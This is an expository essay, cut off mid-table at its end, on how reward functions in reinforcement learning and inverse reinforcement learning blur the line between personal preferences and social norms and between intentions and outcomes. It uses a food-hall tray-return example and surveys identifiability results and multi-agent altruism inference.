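# Preferences, social norms, intentions and outcomes in the reward functions of learning agents

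## The two distinctions and why a single reward hides them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. At each step, the agent's reward function calculates the reward as a number. A designer can build many considerations into this function, including the agent's task, the wishes of people nearby and local customs, but the function treats them all as amounts on one scale.

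Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, objected that this scale hides two differences that matter to people. They wrote that "without further differentiation" a reward function would not distinguish between "others' personal preferences and community-based social norms" or between "reward for intentions and reward for outcomes". They added that even sophisticated inverse reinforcement learners, programs that work out a reward function by watching someone behave, do not make these distinctions.

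Malle and colleagues make the objection in two sentences in the background section of a paper on robot design. They support it with a few citations and offer no proof or experiment. They cite Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016), *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, for the premise that goals, other people's interests and ethical rules can all enter one reward function. They cite Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, for the importance of the distinctions. That paper argues that learning from behaviour alone leaves out intentions, reasons, norms and counterfactuals. Malle and colleagues take their example of a sophisticated learner from Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They also grant that some systems do separate widely held norms from one person's quirks, by looking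 at how behaviour is distributed across many agents, so the objection applies only to a reward function to which nobody has added anything.

### Rewards, policies and inference from behaviour

The usual model of a reward-driven agent is the Markov decision process. Abel and colleagues define it by five ingredients: a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T(s, a, s′) for the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward function R(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards arriving later. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The best policy is the one with the largest expected total

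E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … ].

A diner has just finished lunch in a food hall. She can walk out, which gives a reward of 0, or carry her tray to the rack, which gives −1 for the effort and 3 at the next step, when the tray is in the rack. With γ = 0.9, carrying the tray is worth −1 + 0.9 × 3 = 1.7, so the best policy is to carry it. If a racked tray gave a reward of only 1, carrying it would be worth −0.1 and she would walk out.

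Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) works backwards from behaviour to a reward function. The observer knows the layout of the hall and the effort of the walk, sees the diner carry her tray, and looks for a reward function that makes this her best choice. Any value for a racked tray above 1/0.9, or about 1.11, fits, so 3 and 50 would both explain what she did. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes this ambiguity as a problem that machine learning shares with economics, where researchers have long inferred preferences from sequences of choices. The method also assumes that the person acts close to optimally, which *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) calls a big limitation when the person is still learning. If a newcomer leaves her tray because she has not found the rack, a standard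 IRL program would infer that she does not care about trays.

Even an observer who could determine that the value is exactly 3 could not tell from that number why a racked tray is worth 3 to her.

The Burning Room problem, which Abel and colleagues built to show the strengths of the framework, clearly shows the merging. A robot must fetch an object from a room that may be on fire. It earns 10 for bringing the object out by the short route and 6 by the long, safer one. It loses 10 if the object burns and 0.5 if it stops to ask its owner whether the object or the robot matters more. The penalty for losing the robot is 20 if the owner values it above the object and 5 otherwise. The reward puts task success, the nuisance of a question and one person's attachment to a machine on the same scale. Abel and colleagues call the hidden part of this reward an "ethical utility function" and describe the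 robot's question as asking what is moral, although the answer reveals only what one owner prefers.

Cooperative IRL, introduced by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, is more elaborate. A human and a robot play a game in which both receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that only the human knows. The robot therefore has a reason to watch the human and ask questions, and the human has a reason to teach it. The shared reward also avoids an odd result of plain IRL, in which a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning and adopts the inferred reward as its own would try to get coffee for itself.

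In one of their examples, a human and a robot make office supplies, and p paperclips and q staples are worth θp + (1 − θ)q to the human. The human can make two items, and the robot can make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49. If the human ignores the robot, she makes two staples, and a robot that takes this as a clear preference for staples makes 90 of them, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02 but can signal that she is nearly indifferent, so the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her.

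All this sophistication goes into finding θ, which shifts in exactly the same way whether she favours staples because her office has a rule against paperclips or because she simply likes them. The definition allows any set of parameters, so a designer could reserve part of θ for norms, but the definition itself doesn't include such a part. The citation therefore supports what Malle and colleagues say about the first distinction.

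### What makes something a norm

Malle and colleagues define a norm as an instruction, in a given community, to perform or not perform an action in a given context, provided that enough members demand this of each other and do in fact follow it. They write it as a tuple:

N := ⟨S, C, A, D_f, P⟩

S now denotes the community instead of the set of states, C is the context, and A is the action. D is a deontic operator, which marks the action as required, permitted or forbidden. Its subscript f is the force of the demand, which ranges from −1 for the strongest prohibitions through 0 for permissions to +1 for the strongest prescriptions. P is prevalence, the extent to which the community complies.

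Their test case is a coffee shop. Many people put milk in their coffee but do not demand that others do the same, so this is a widespread preference. People also line up to order, and they do demand that of one another, so queueing is a norm. Both behaviors are prevalent, and they differ only in f. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) makes the same point with a beach on a warm day, where many people eat ice cream and many stand in line for it, but only standing in line is guided by a norm.

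Combining many people's preferences does not distinguish a shared preference from a social norm. Abel and colleagues suggest that an agent with several teachers might maximise some combination of their preferences. If the teachers were a hundred coffee drinkers who liked milk, the combined reward for adding milk would be high, but it would not show whether anyone would object to black coffee.

The 2019 paper adds two refinements. It leaves punishment out of the definition, because a community might uphold a norm without ever having needed to punish anyone. It also makes compliance depend on motive, so two people can make identical movements while only one of them complies. Someone complies with a norm, in the sense of Malle and colleagues, only if she knows that others follow it and demand it, and acts as she does because of that.

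A reward function has fewer components than this tuple. The state can include the context, the action is already an input, and the size of the reward can represent force. Community and prevalence are left out unless the designer adds them to the state description.

### One tray, four reasons

Suppose the diner is having lunch with her aunt, in a hall where diners expect one another to return their trays and inspectors warn those who do not. She returns hers. She may like leaving a clear table, or she may do it for her aunt, who likes a tidy table but would never mention it. She may also be following the norm or avoiding a reproach. Any of these motives could make a tray on the rack worth more than 1.11 to her, and the walk to the rack looks the same in each case.

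Her possible reasons lead to different choices when something about the lunch changes. The table assumes that she has only one of these reasons and that only one thing changes at a time.

| Her reason | The aunt stays at home | No inspectors and no other diners | Another town, where staff clear tables and nobody expects diners to |
|---|---|---|---|
| She likes a clear table | returns it | returns it | returns it |
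| She wants to please her aunt | leaves it | returns it | returns it |
| She follows the norm | returns it | returns it | leaves it |
| She wants to avoid reproach | returns it | leaves it | leaves it |

Every row is different, so an observer who saw her in all three settings could tell which reason she was acting on, but seeing only the original lunch would not be enough, no matter how often it was repeated. The norm row follows from the definition. If she acts because others follow the rule and demand it, she no longer has that reason where they do neither. Real diners will be harder to read, because their reasons mix and a habit can outlast the norm that started it.

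*Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025) offers good evidence that the norm row describes some people, and that talk of norms doesn't always come down to wants and fears. Its framework separates respect for rules, outside incentives, social expectations and concern for others, and its experiments, with 14,034 participants in all, add or remove these one by one. In the basic version, a participant moves a circle across a screen to a finishing line while a sum of 20 money units shrinks by one unit per second. The only rule is to wait at a red light until it turns green. Participants act alone and anonymously, and breaking the rule harms nobody and carries no penalty. Waiting cost them about half of their possible earnings, yet 70 per cent waited, as did 58 per cent in a version that first tested whether they understood this cost.

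This rule came from an experimenter rather than a community, so it is a minimal norm. But when Gächter and colleagues asked outside observers what most people would think of following it, nearly 80 per cent answered "very socially appropriate". A model that included only the wants and fear of punishment of the experiment's participants would have mispredicted more than half of them.

Outside the laboratory, the reasons are much harder to separate. Singapore's National Environment Agency (NEA) enforces tray return at the city's hawker centres, which are public food halls. NEA's *cleaner tables in hawker centres and coffeeshops* gives an average return rate of 65 per cent for August 2021, before enforcement began, and 93 per cent for April 2024. A Lianhe Zaobao headline, *强制归还餐具见成效 回收率达94%* (2026), puts the rate at 94 per cent. The agency sent 628 warning letters in the first half of 2025;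 in the first half of 2026 it sent 52 and issued three fines, according to AsiaOne's *NEA issues 52 warnings, 3 fines over tray return lapses* (2026).

Either fear of a fine or a norm that took hold with the help of the fines would explain the rise in returns. The drop in warnings doesn't show which is responsible, because a new norm, diners learning the penalty for getting caught, and fewer patrols would all explain it equally well. To find out, someone would have to suspend the penalty in some of the halls or follow the same diners to another country.

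Changing the group an agent is in solves part of the problem. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, model agents that weigh their own welfare against that of others, and find that placing the agents in different groups reliably identifies both what an agent wants for itself and how much it cares about the rest. This separates the first two rows of the table but does not distinguish the third, because caring about other people is different from meeting a community's demand. The participants who waited at the red light, for example, met such a demand without helping anyone.

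*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) raises a more basic challenge. It argues that personal preferences are themselves products of social norms, and that people construct them afresh from memory, identity and the present social setting rather than acting on a fixed list. The diner might like a clear table only because she grew up among people who returned their trays. Preferences and norms may still be distinct, since a taste with a social origin can outlast a move to a town without the norm. But the theory undermines the assumption behind the first row of the table, that her liking stays the same when her surroundings change. If the theory is right, the first and third rows should become more alike the longer she lives in the new town.

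### Two readings of "reward for intentions"

The second half of the objection is less clear. "Reward for intentions" could mean the feedback an agent receives for its own acts or the value an agent places on the acts of others, and Malle and colleagues do not specify which.

If the reward is read as feedback, a robot that trips over a bag while carrying a tray and smashes the bowls gets a low score from a trainer who scores results and a high score from one who scores attempts. The robot receives only a number, so if it gets −5, it cannot tell whether the trainer disapproved of what it was trying to do or only regretted the broken bowls. The two call for different changes in its behaviour.

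On the other reading, the robot is the judge. It watches one diner trip while carrying his tray to the rack. Another shoves his tray aside to make room for his phone, and the tray happens to slide onto a cleaner's trolley. A robot whose reward depends only on where the crockery ends up ranks the second diner higher, while one that gave weight to what the diners were trying to do would rank the first higher. A system could handle one of these tasks well and the other badly, so evidence about trainers' feedback does not settle how an agent values other people's conduct.

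IRL has more to do with aims than the objection implies. An agent in a Markov decision process chooses by expected reward, before the outcome is known. Suppose the diner has a one-in-ten chance of tripping, at a loss of 5. Carrying the tray is then worth −1 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 5) = 0.98, so she still carries it. An observer who knows the odds and sees her fall can still infer from her choice that she wanted the tray in the rack. Giving her credit for that aim is a further step, which ordinary IRL does not include.

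A Markov decision process can attach reward to an action itself, as the R(s, a) of Abel and colleagues does. A designer can therefore reward a robot for delivering a message politely, even when a blunt delivery would have conveyed the same information. Malle and colleagues' further complaint that in a plain Markov decision process "the end entirely justifies the means", because an action has value only through the change of state it brings about, goes too far as a point about the formalism. But rewarding polite actions is not the same as rewarding good intentions, since a robot can be polite for all sorts of ends.

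### Why the merger matters in new situations

None of this would cause trouble for an agent that only had to repeat what it had seen, because it could copy the diner and ignore her reasons. But people infer reward functions to predict or produce behaviour in cases they have not observed. Rawat and Rust describe what they believe to be the largest published use of IRL. Researchers fitted a model of route preferences to 110 million Google Maps trips and used it to recommend routes, which improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. Rawat and Rust also describe economists who estimated the preferences of Danish car buyers under one of the world's highest car taxes, then calculated what they would do under lower taxes that Denmark had hardly ever tried.

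Both exercises depend on the inferred preferences staying the same when the environment changes. A driver who avoids a residential street might dislike its bends, or might be respecting a local norm against through traffic. A single penalty for that street fits both drivers' behavior until the residents stop minding the traffic, after which it no longer fits the driver who was respecting the norm.

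A robot can mistake a norm for a taste, or a taste for a norm. A household robot that took the diner's norm for a taste would carry her plates into the kitchen of a restaurant with table service, because it believed she would enjoy that. One that took the aunt's taste for a norm might expect strangers to clear their tables for the aunt's sake. Norms and tastes also differ in who can cancel them. The aunt can cancel her own preference by saying "leave it, I don't mind", but she cannot release her niece from what everyone else in the hall expects.

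A single reward function could in principle get all of these cases right, if the state recorded who was present, what the community demanded and whether anyone was watching. A common scale is not itself the problem, and Malle and colleagues want one too, because a robot must sometimes trade speed against politeness. They propose deontic force as the scale, and treat "Be efficient" as a mild prescription with a force of 0.3. The difference is that their robot would store each norm as a separate entry with its own context and force, and human teachers would correct it as it proposed actions. When it arrived in the town where staff clear the tables, it could drop the entry for trays and keep the one for queues.

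## Mathematical results on what behaviour reveals about preferences and norms

A robot that stores each norm as a separate entry could learn the norms by watching people, but it would have to work out how much of their behaviour comes from norms and how much from their preferences. A small model shows why watching people may not be enough to separate the two.

Let u be how much a diner likes returning her tray, after subtracting the effort of the walk, and let n be the extra pull she feels because of the norm. Both numbers compare returning the tray with leaving it, which counts as 0. Suppose she returns it with probability

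P = 1 / (1 + e^−(u + n)).

This is the logistic function, which equals one half when u + n is 0 and approaches 1 as u + n grows. Rawat and Rust explain why economists use it for choices. A person takes whichever option is best at the time, but influences the observer cannot see, such as a heavy bag or a phone call, change the value of each option from day to day. If those influences follow one standard distribution, the choice probabilities take the logistic form. The typical size of the influences sets the unit in which u and n are measured.

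Turning the formula round gives the log-odds of returning the tray:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = u + n.

A diner who returns her tray 88 per cent of the time has log-odds of ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2. She may like returning it (u = 2) and feel no norm (n = 0), or she may dislike the errand (u = −1) and feel a strong norm (n = 3). Observing ten thousand more lunches would give a more precise estimate of the 88 per cent, but both explanations would still fit. Her behaviour would differ between them only if the norm disappeared, in which case she would still return 88 per cent of her trays under the first explanation but 27 per cent under the second.

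Watching more people doesn't help either. Suppose two other diners in the same hall return their trays 73 and 50 per cent of the time (log-odds of about 1 and 0). If the norm pulls equally on all three diners, the observer has three equations and four unknowns, which are each diner's liking and the shared n. The likings could be 2, 1 and 0 with n = 0, or −1, −2 and −3 with n = 3. Each new diner adds one equation and one unknown, so the observer is always one equation short. If the strength of the norm's pull varies between people, each new diner adds two unknowns but only one equation, so the shortage grows.

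Observing many diners lets us compare their preferences. If the first and second diners feel the same pull from the norm, the first likes the errand one unit more than the second, whatever n is. We can also see how common the behaviour is, but this doesn't show that a norm causes it, since many people take milk in their coffee just because they like it.

### What separates liking from the norm

The most direct remedy is to observe the same diner in a town without the norm. If she returns 62 per cent of her trays there, her log-odds are 0.5. Since no norm applies there, this value is u, and the remaining 1.5 of her log-odds at home is n.

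This subtraction assumes that her liking is the same abroad and that the norm's pull falls to zero there. If a pull of 0.5 remains abroad out of habit, the true values are u = 0 and n = 2, and the observer has underestimated the norm. The observer can just as easily overestimate it. Where staff clear the tables within a minute, a diner who likes a clear table gets one without walking, so her u falls for a reason unrelated to norms. Her liking may also depend on the norm itself, and people seem to think that norms change what others want. A good comparison town would differ from home in the norm and in as little else as possible.

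An observer who cannot travel could assume that likings average zero across diners. Then n must equal the average log-odds of the three diners, which is 1, and their likings are 1, 0 and −1. But if the average liking is really −1, n is 2. The assumption has to fix the average liking, because assuming only that likings follow a bell curve would leave n as uncertain as before.

More data can make a wrong assumption of this kind look better supported. A program might start by assuming that n and each diner's liking come from normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. After measuring one diner with log-odds of 2, it divides the 2 evenly between n and the diner's liking, and so estimates n = 1. After measuring a hundred diners whose log-odds average 2, it estimates n = 1.98, with a standard deviation of only 0.1. If those diners return their trays only because they like to, the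 program is almost certain of a norm that does not exist.

A weaker assumption would give a safer but less precise answer. If the diners all have the same n and none of them enjoys the errand, so that no u is above 0, then n must be at least 2, because one diner has log-odds of 2.

Third, data on enforcement can help. Suppose that diners in one hall return 73 per cent of their trays and somebody complains about 10 per cent of those abandoned, while in another hall the figures are 88 and 30 per cent. The log-odds of returning a tray rise from 1 to 2 as the rate of complaint rises by 0.2, so a straight line through the two halls gives log-odds of 0.5 where nobody complains. This estimate puts u at 0.5, and n at 1.5 in the stricter hall.

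The calculation assumes that diners in the two halls have the same likings on average and that the norm's influence is proportional to the rate of complaint. The second assumption is doubtful. A community can uphold a norm without complaining, in which case the 0.5 includes some of the norm's influence. The line could also reflect fear of reproach. Complaints can occur only when someone leaves a tray, so if 99 per cent of diners comply, there is only one opportunity to complain per hundred lunches. Enforcement data are better evidence that a demand exists than of how much it affects one person's choice.

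### Many rewards for one policy

The trade-off between u and n is a case of a problem researchers have known about since IRL began. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), Ng and Russell described the class of reward functions that make an observed policy optimal, then proposed choosing the one that most sharply distinguishes this policy from other policies. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) that a constant reward fits any behaviour, because it makes every action optimal.

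Some of the ambiguity concerns when a reward arrives. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that a designer can take any function Φ of the state and replace the reward r with

r′ = r + γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

without changing which policies are best. They called this potential shaping. In the food hall, with γ = 0.9, the −1 for the walk and the 3 for the racked tray came to 1.7. Now let Φ be 2 when the tray is in the rack and 0 otherwise. The walk gives −1 + 0.9 × 2 = 0.8, the racked tray gives 3 − 2 = 1, and the total is 0.8 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.7 again. The first diner puts up with the walk for the sake of the rack, and the second enjoys the walk, yet they behave identically.

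They would stop doing so if a cleaner began taking trays from people on their way to the rack. The first diner would get only the −1, so she would stay at her table. The second would still set off, because she would still get her 0.8.

For a person who chooses with the kind of randomness in the tray model, Cao and colleagues found every reward function that fits. They proved that for any function v of the state there is exactly one, namely

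r(s, a) = σ ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s, a, s′) v(s′),

where π(a | s) is the probability that she takes action a in state s, σ is the amount of randomness, and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The function v turns out to be the total reward she can expect from each state onwards, and her policy puts no limits on it. A count of the unknowns gives the same answer. With N states and K actions there are N × K rewards to find, but only N × (K − 1) independent choice probabilities, so N numbers are always missing. When a person has two options in every state, half of what the observer wants to know is missing.

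The ambiguity also affects intentions and outcomes. Skalse and Abate (2023) showed in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two reward functions rank every policy in an environment in the same order exactly when one can be turned into the other by potential shaping, by multiplying it by a positive number, or by moving reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same. The diner from the earlier example has a one-in-ten chance of tripping. If she gets 3 for racking the tray and −5 for falling, her average reward is 2.2, so she would act the same way if she got 2.2 for trying, whatever happened to the bowls. Watching her in that hall therefore cannot show whether she cares about the result or the attempt. In a crowded hall where diners trip half the time, one who cared about the result would average −1 and leave the tray, while one who cared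 only about trying would still carry it.

### What varied environments add

Changing the environment therefore removes some of the ambiguity. Cao and colleagues proved that an observer can recover the reward up to a constant after seeing behaviour under the same reward in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors. Adding the same constant to every reward does not change the agent's choices.

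Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned "sufficiently different" into a test that a computer can run. For each action a, write the transition probabilities in the two environments as matrices T¹ₐ and T²ₐ, and let I be the identity matrix. Put I − γ₁T¹ₐ and I − γ₂T²ₐ side by side, stack the resulting rows for all actions, and calculate the rank, which is the number of rows that are not combinations of the others. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if

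rank = 2|S| − 1,

where |S| is the number of states.

In the formula of Cao and colleagues, the observer doesn't know one number v(s) for each state in each environment, which gives 2|S| unknowns in all. Because the reward is the same in both environments, each state-action pair gives an equation linking these unknowns. The rank is the number of independent equations, and the −1 in the test comes from the harmless constant.

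These theorems require the reward to be the same in both environments, so they do not separate liking from a norm. Behaviour in two halls with different floor plans but the same norm could reveal the reward for a racked tray exactly, but that reward would still be the sum u + n. Two towns with different norms do not meet the requirement, because a racked tray is worth u + n in one and u in the other.

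A designer can restore the requirement by making "the norm holds here" part of the state, as the previous section suggested. But no diner can change a town's norm by carrying a tray, so the norm is an exogenous variable, meaning that its course depends only on its own past. Rolland and colleagues proved that when the state includes such a variable, no number of demonstrators is enough to identify the reward, even up to a constant. For example, the observer can never rule out a reward that adds a fixed bonus for every moment the diner spends in a town with the norm, whatever she does there. The observer therefore can't tell whether she is happier living under the norm, but the bonus doesn't affect her choices about trays, and so doesn't affect n.

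A reward is easier to identify when there are fewer candidates. Rolland and colleagues also consider rewards that are weighted sums of chosen features, and find that the weights are easier to identify when there are fewer features. Their theorem assumes that no feature is a combination of the others. A designer might give u and n one feature each, "the tray is in the rack" and "the tray is in the rack and the norm holds". In a thousand halls that all have the norm, the two features always take the same values, so the assumption fails, but adding one hall without the norm is enough to make them differ.

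Economists often resolve the ambiguity by assuming a value for the reward of one action in each state. The tray model's reward of 0 for leaving the tray is an example. Rawat and Rust warn that such assumptions are "far from innocuous", because a wrong value produces wrong reward estimates even when the model fits the observed behaviour perfectly.

### The split between planning and reward

So far we have assumed that the observer knows how the diner turns her wants into actions. But Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that real people systematically depart from the near-optimal choices that IRL assumes. For instance, most IRL work assumes people discount the future at a constant rate, although much behavioural research suggests that they discount the near future more steeply than the far future. An observer might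 therefore want to infer how people plan as well as what they want.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot determine both a person's reward function and their planner, the rule that turns any reward function into a policy. A reward function R and a planner p fit a person if p(R) is the policy that the person follows. For any policy and any reward function, some planner fits, because a planner can ignore its input and always produce the observed policy.

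That planner is absurd, and the obvious reply is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this does not work. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and show that three absurd explanations are about as short as any explanation can be:

- The person wants nothing, and her planner always produces the observed policy.
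- The person wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, and she plans perfectly.
- The person wants to avoid exactly what she does at each moment, and she plans as badly as possible.

They also show that reversing both the reward and the planner in any sensible pair gives another pair of about the same length. Favouring short explanations therefore gives no reason to conclude that the diner likes clear tables, rather than that the diner hates them and consistently acts against that preference.

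These results assume a "reasonable" programming language, in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation people would accept is longer than the absurd ones, because it has to record every human bias and its size. They do not prove this conjecture, but the mirror-image result does not depend on it.

Observing more situations doesn't necessarily help, because the absurd planners can fit behaviour in those too. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about what people plausibly want or how they plausibly plan, not social norms. In their example, Alice calls in a poker game while holding a full house that loses only if her opponent Bob has four tens. Her call is consistent with two exactly opposite rewards. She may want the money and expect to win, judging by the cards,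 or she may want to please Bob by letting him win and expect to lose, judging by his confident manner. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest looking inside Alice's decision procedure to see which way she estimates her chances, though this works only if the observer knows what the procedure's parts represent.

The tray model put the norm into the reward, where n is weighed against effort and liking, but the norm could equally belong to the planner. Suppose that a diner with u = −1 follows the rule and returns her tray without weighing anything at 84 per cent of her lunches. At the others she does as she likes, and returns it 27 per cent of the time. Overall she returns 0.84 + 0.16 × 0.27, or 88 per cent, of her trays, so a third explanation fits the original observation.

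Moving the rack to another floor would help to identify a diner who applies the rule without weighing it. If the extra walk lowers u by 2, both of the original explanations predict log-odds of 0 and a return rate of 50 per cent, whereas this diner would still return about 84 per cent. Making compliance harder can therefore show whether she weighs the norm against other things, although it cannot separate u from n. The test works only because it compares two particular planners. By Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, any reward would fit either result if paired with a suitable planner.

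The designer therefore has to decide where norms belong before estimating their strength from the data. Some algorithms treat norms as constraints shared by many demonstrators and so place them outside the reward.

### Watching agents in different company

Villin and Dimitrakakis make such a decision for regard for others, and show how much then becomes identifiable. They give agent i in a group g of m agents the reward

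R(g, i) = rᵢ(s, aᵢ) + (λᵢ / (m − 1)) × Σ rₖ(s, aₖ),

where the sum runs over the other members k of the group. The agent's own reward rᵢ depends on the state and its own action. The weight λᵢ measures its altruism. At 0 the agent ignores the others, at 1 it values their average reward as much as its own, and at −1 it gains from their losses as much as it gains from its own reward.

The model assumes that agents know what the others want and that λᵢ stays the same whoever agent i interacts with. For their theoretical results, Villin and Dimitrakakis also assume that the agents have reached a quantal response equilibrium, in which each agent responds to the others' behaviour with the same kind of slightly random choice as the diner in the tray model.

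They first assume that the observer already knows every λ. Watching one group then identifies the agents' own rewards only up to potential shaping, as in ordinary IRL. Watching agent i in two groups gives the observer more information. Its companions' actions affect which state comes next, so changing its companions is like changing its environment. The condition of Rolland and colleagues therefore applies, with transition matrices that include the companions' behaviour. If the rank is again 2|S| − 1, a purely selfish agent's reward is identifiable up to a constant. The reward of an agent that cares about others is more ambiguous, because a change in its own reward could be offset by changes in theirs. Observing every agent in two groups that meet the rank condition removes this ambiguity.

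In their main theorem, the observer no longer knows λ. When there is one more agent than a group can hold and the observer sees each agent in two groups, the observer can recover every λ exactly and every agent's own reward up to a constant if and only if the rank condition holds for each agent's pair of groups. In the best case, three groups are enough.

The example of the diner and her aunt shows why the observer has to watch every agent. Suppose the diner returns 88 per cent of her trays when she eats with her aunt and 62 per cent when she eats with a colleague who doesn't care about tables. Her log-odds are 1.5 higher with her aunt, so λ times the value of a tidy table to the aunt is 1.5. The diner may care about her aunt as much as herself (λ = 1), with the table worth 1.5 to the aunt, or half as much (λ = 0.5), with the table worth 3. The observer has to learn which is true from the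 aunt's own behaviour. If the observer doubles the table's value in the aunt's reward to make up for a smaller λ, that reward no longer fits what the aunt does in her other groups.

The proof assumes that the companions' rewards vary from state to state. If every state were equally good for a companion, the diner's behaviour would reveal nothing about how much the diner cared for him.

### How well this works in simulations

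The theorem also assumes perfect knowledge of how the agents behave, and Villin and Dimitrakakis say that its rank condition is hard to check in practice. They therefore built programs that start with a prior, an initial guess about which rewards are likely, and update it using demonstrations. Their direct method (DRP) calculates how likely the demonstrations would be if the agents were in equilibrium. Their policy-first method (PORP) estimates the agents' policies and then favours rewards under which those policies are nearly optimal. One version (PSG) measures how far each agent is from the slightly random response the model predicts, and another (QIG) measures how much an agent could gain by changing its policy.

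The main test used randomly generated games with three players, 512 states and five actions. The players came from a pool of four agents, so there were four possible groups of three. The programs received 200 demonstrations of 1,000 steps each, either divided equally among the groups or all from one group. Villin and Dimitrakakis scaled the errors so that random guessing scores 1, and averaged them over ten runs. Two existing methods, MAMQL and MAAIRL, could learn from only one group.

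| Method | Error in λ, four groups | Error in λ, one group |
|---|---|---|
| PORP with PSG | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| PORP with QIG | 0.392 | 1.431 |
| DRP | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| MAMQL | – | 0.855 |
| MAAIRL | – | 3.313 |

For the best method, varying which agents played together reduced the error in λ by a factor of about fifteen and the error in the agents' own rewards by a factor of about seven, without more data. In smaller games with four players drawn from a pool of six agents, as few as five groups substantially reduced the ambiguity. Adding more groups also had a drawback, because each group then had fewer demonstrations.

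The direct method fits the theory poorly, since it did nearly as well with one group as with four. Its assumptions probably explain this. The simulated agents were in equilibrium, as the method assumes, and its prior ruled out many of the rewards that the theorem leaves open. The method was less reliable in the four-player games. In another test, Villin and Dimitrakakis made the prior over rewards almost flat, and the estimates of the agents' own rewards became no better than random guesses. The estimates therefore depended partly on an assumption about the distribution of likings, as in the tray model.

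Their second test used a kitchen based on the video game Overcooked, with 3,420 states. Three simulated chefs worked in pairs. One got a reward for delivering soup, one for cooking it, and one for both. All three were selfish or slightly hostile, with λ between −0.25 and 0. A program had to infer each chef's preferences from 1,000 demonstrations, then replace one chef with an AI partner set to any chosen level of altruism.

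With demonstrations from all three pairs, PORP with PSG had an error of 0.008 in λ and 0.016 in the chefs' own rewards. With one pair, the errors were 0.076 and 0.225. The error in how well the remaining chef did, relative to having a partner that used the true rewards, was 0.025 after learning from three pairs and 0.330 after learning from one. With MAMQL, it was 0.450. As MAMQL's AI partner was set to be kinder, the chef did no better and sometimes did worse, because MAMQL had misclassified some of the chefs' hostility as things they wanted.

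This example clearly shows how merging two parts of a reward can cause harm, and one way to remedy it. But the simulated chefs followed the same equation that the program was trying to fit, so the experiment shows that the method can recover λ when the model is true, not whether the model describes people.

### Why the weight does not measure norms

Even a perfect estimate of λ would not measure n, because λ multiplies what the diner's companions want, and a norm can bind her when none of them wants anything. Suppose her true values are u = 0.5 and n = 1.5, she has no particular regard for others, and everyone she eats with lives in the same town. She returns 88 per cent of her trays whether she eats with her aunt, her colleague or strangers. Since the company makes no difference, the program would correctly infer that λ is 0, but it would also infer that returning a tray is worth 2 to her,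 and so count the whole norm as her own taste. The theorem would still be true, because it identifies rᵢ, which here is u + n.

The program can also make the opposite mistake. If the diner's aunt scolds people who leave their trays and her colleague does not, the diner might return 88 per cent of her trays with her aunt and 62 per cent with her colleague. These figures match those of the considerate niece, so the program would infer that the diner cares about her aunt. It therefore mistakes a norm for a taste when all her companions enforce it, and can mistake it for kindness when only some of them do.

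A designer could add a third term to the reward that applies only in communities that demand the act. To estimate it, the designer would need to observe groups from a town with the norm and groups from a town without it, and to assume that what the diner likes and how much she cares about others are the same in both. Villin and Dimitrakakis list fixed altruism among their model's simplifications, and suggest letting it depend on what has happened between the agents.

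## Norms that depend on what happened earlier

What a norm requires can also depend on what people have done before. Suppose the diner and her aunt take turns paying for lunch. Whether the diner should pay today depends on who paid last time, and nothing at the till shows who did. If her reward depends only on the current state and action, as the Markov property requires, it cannot be higher for paying on her turn than for paying out of turn.

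Arnold and colleagues were responding to a proposal that machines could learn human values through IRL, and they built the formal part of their case against IRL on norms of this kind. They say IRL leaves out intentions, reasons, norms and counterfactuals, which they illustrate with a person who opens a fire hydrant. Her intention affects which consequences others hold her responsible for. Her reason might be to put out a fire or to keep people safe. Norms can conflict, since cooling off neighbourhood children in a heatwave may break drought restrictions on water use. Bystanders will also ask what else she could have done, and whether she would have done the same in ordinary circumstances.

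Much of this concerns explanation. A robot in a queue might need to explain that it wants a ticket, or how a queue works. A program that has only associated certain movements with the words "standing in line" could not explain either. The complaint about counterfactuals is weaker if it concerns prediction, a main purpose of inverse reinforcement learning.

Arnold and colleagues also describe an agent that can buy or steal a 30-dollar trinket from a shop. The trinket is worth 60 dollars to the agent, so buying it gains the agent 30. Stealing it gains 60 − 100q, where q is the chance of getting caught and 100 is the penalty, so the agent steals whenever q is below 0.3. An IRL program that watched this agent would learn to shoplift. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that any method that learns morality by observation has this problem, whereas their three-state example is aimed at IRL in particular.

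### A choice that alternates

The example has three states, and the agent has a real choice in only one of them.

| State | Available actions |
|---|---|
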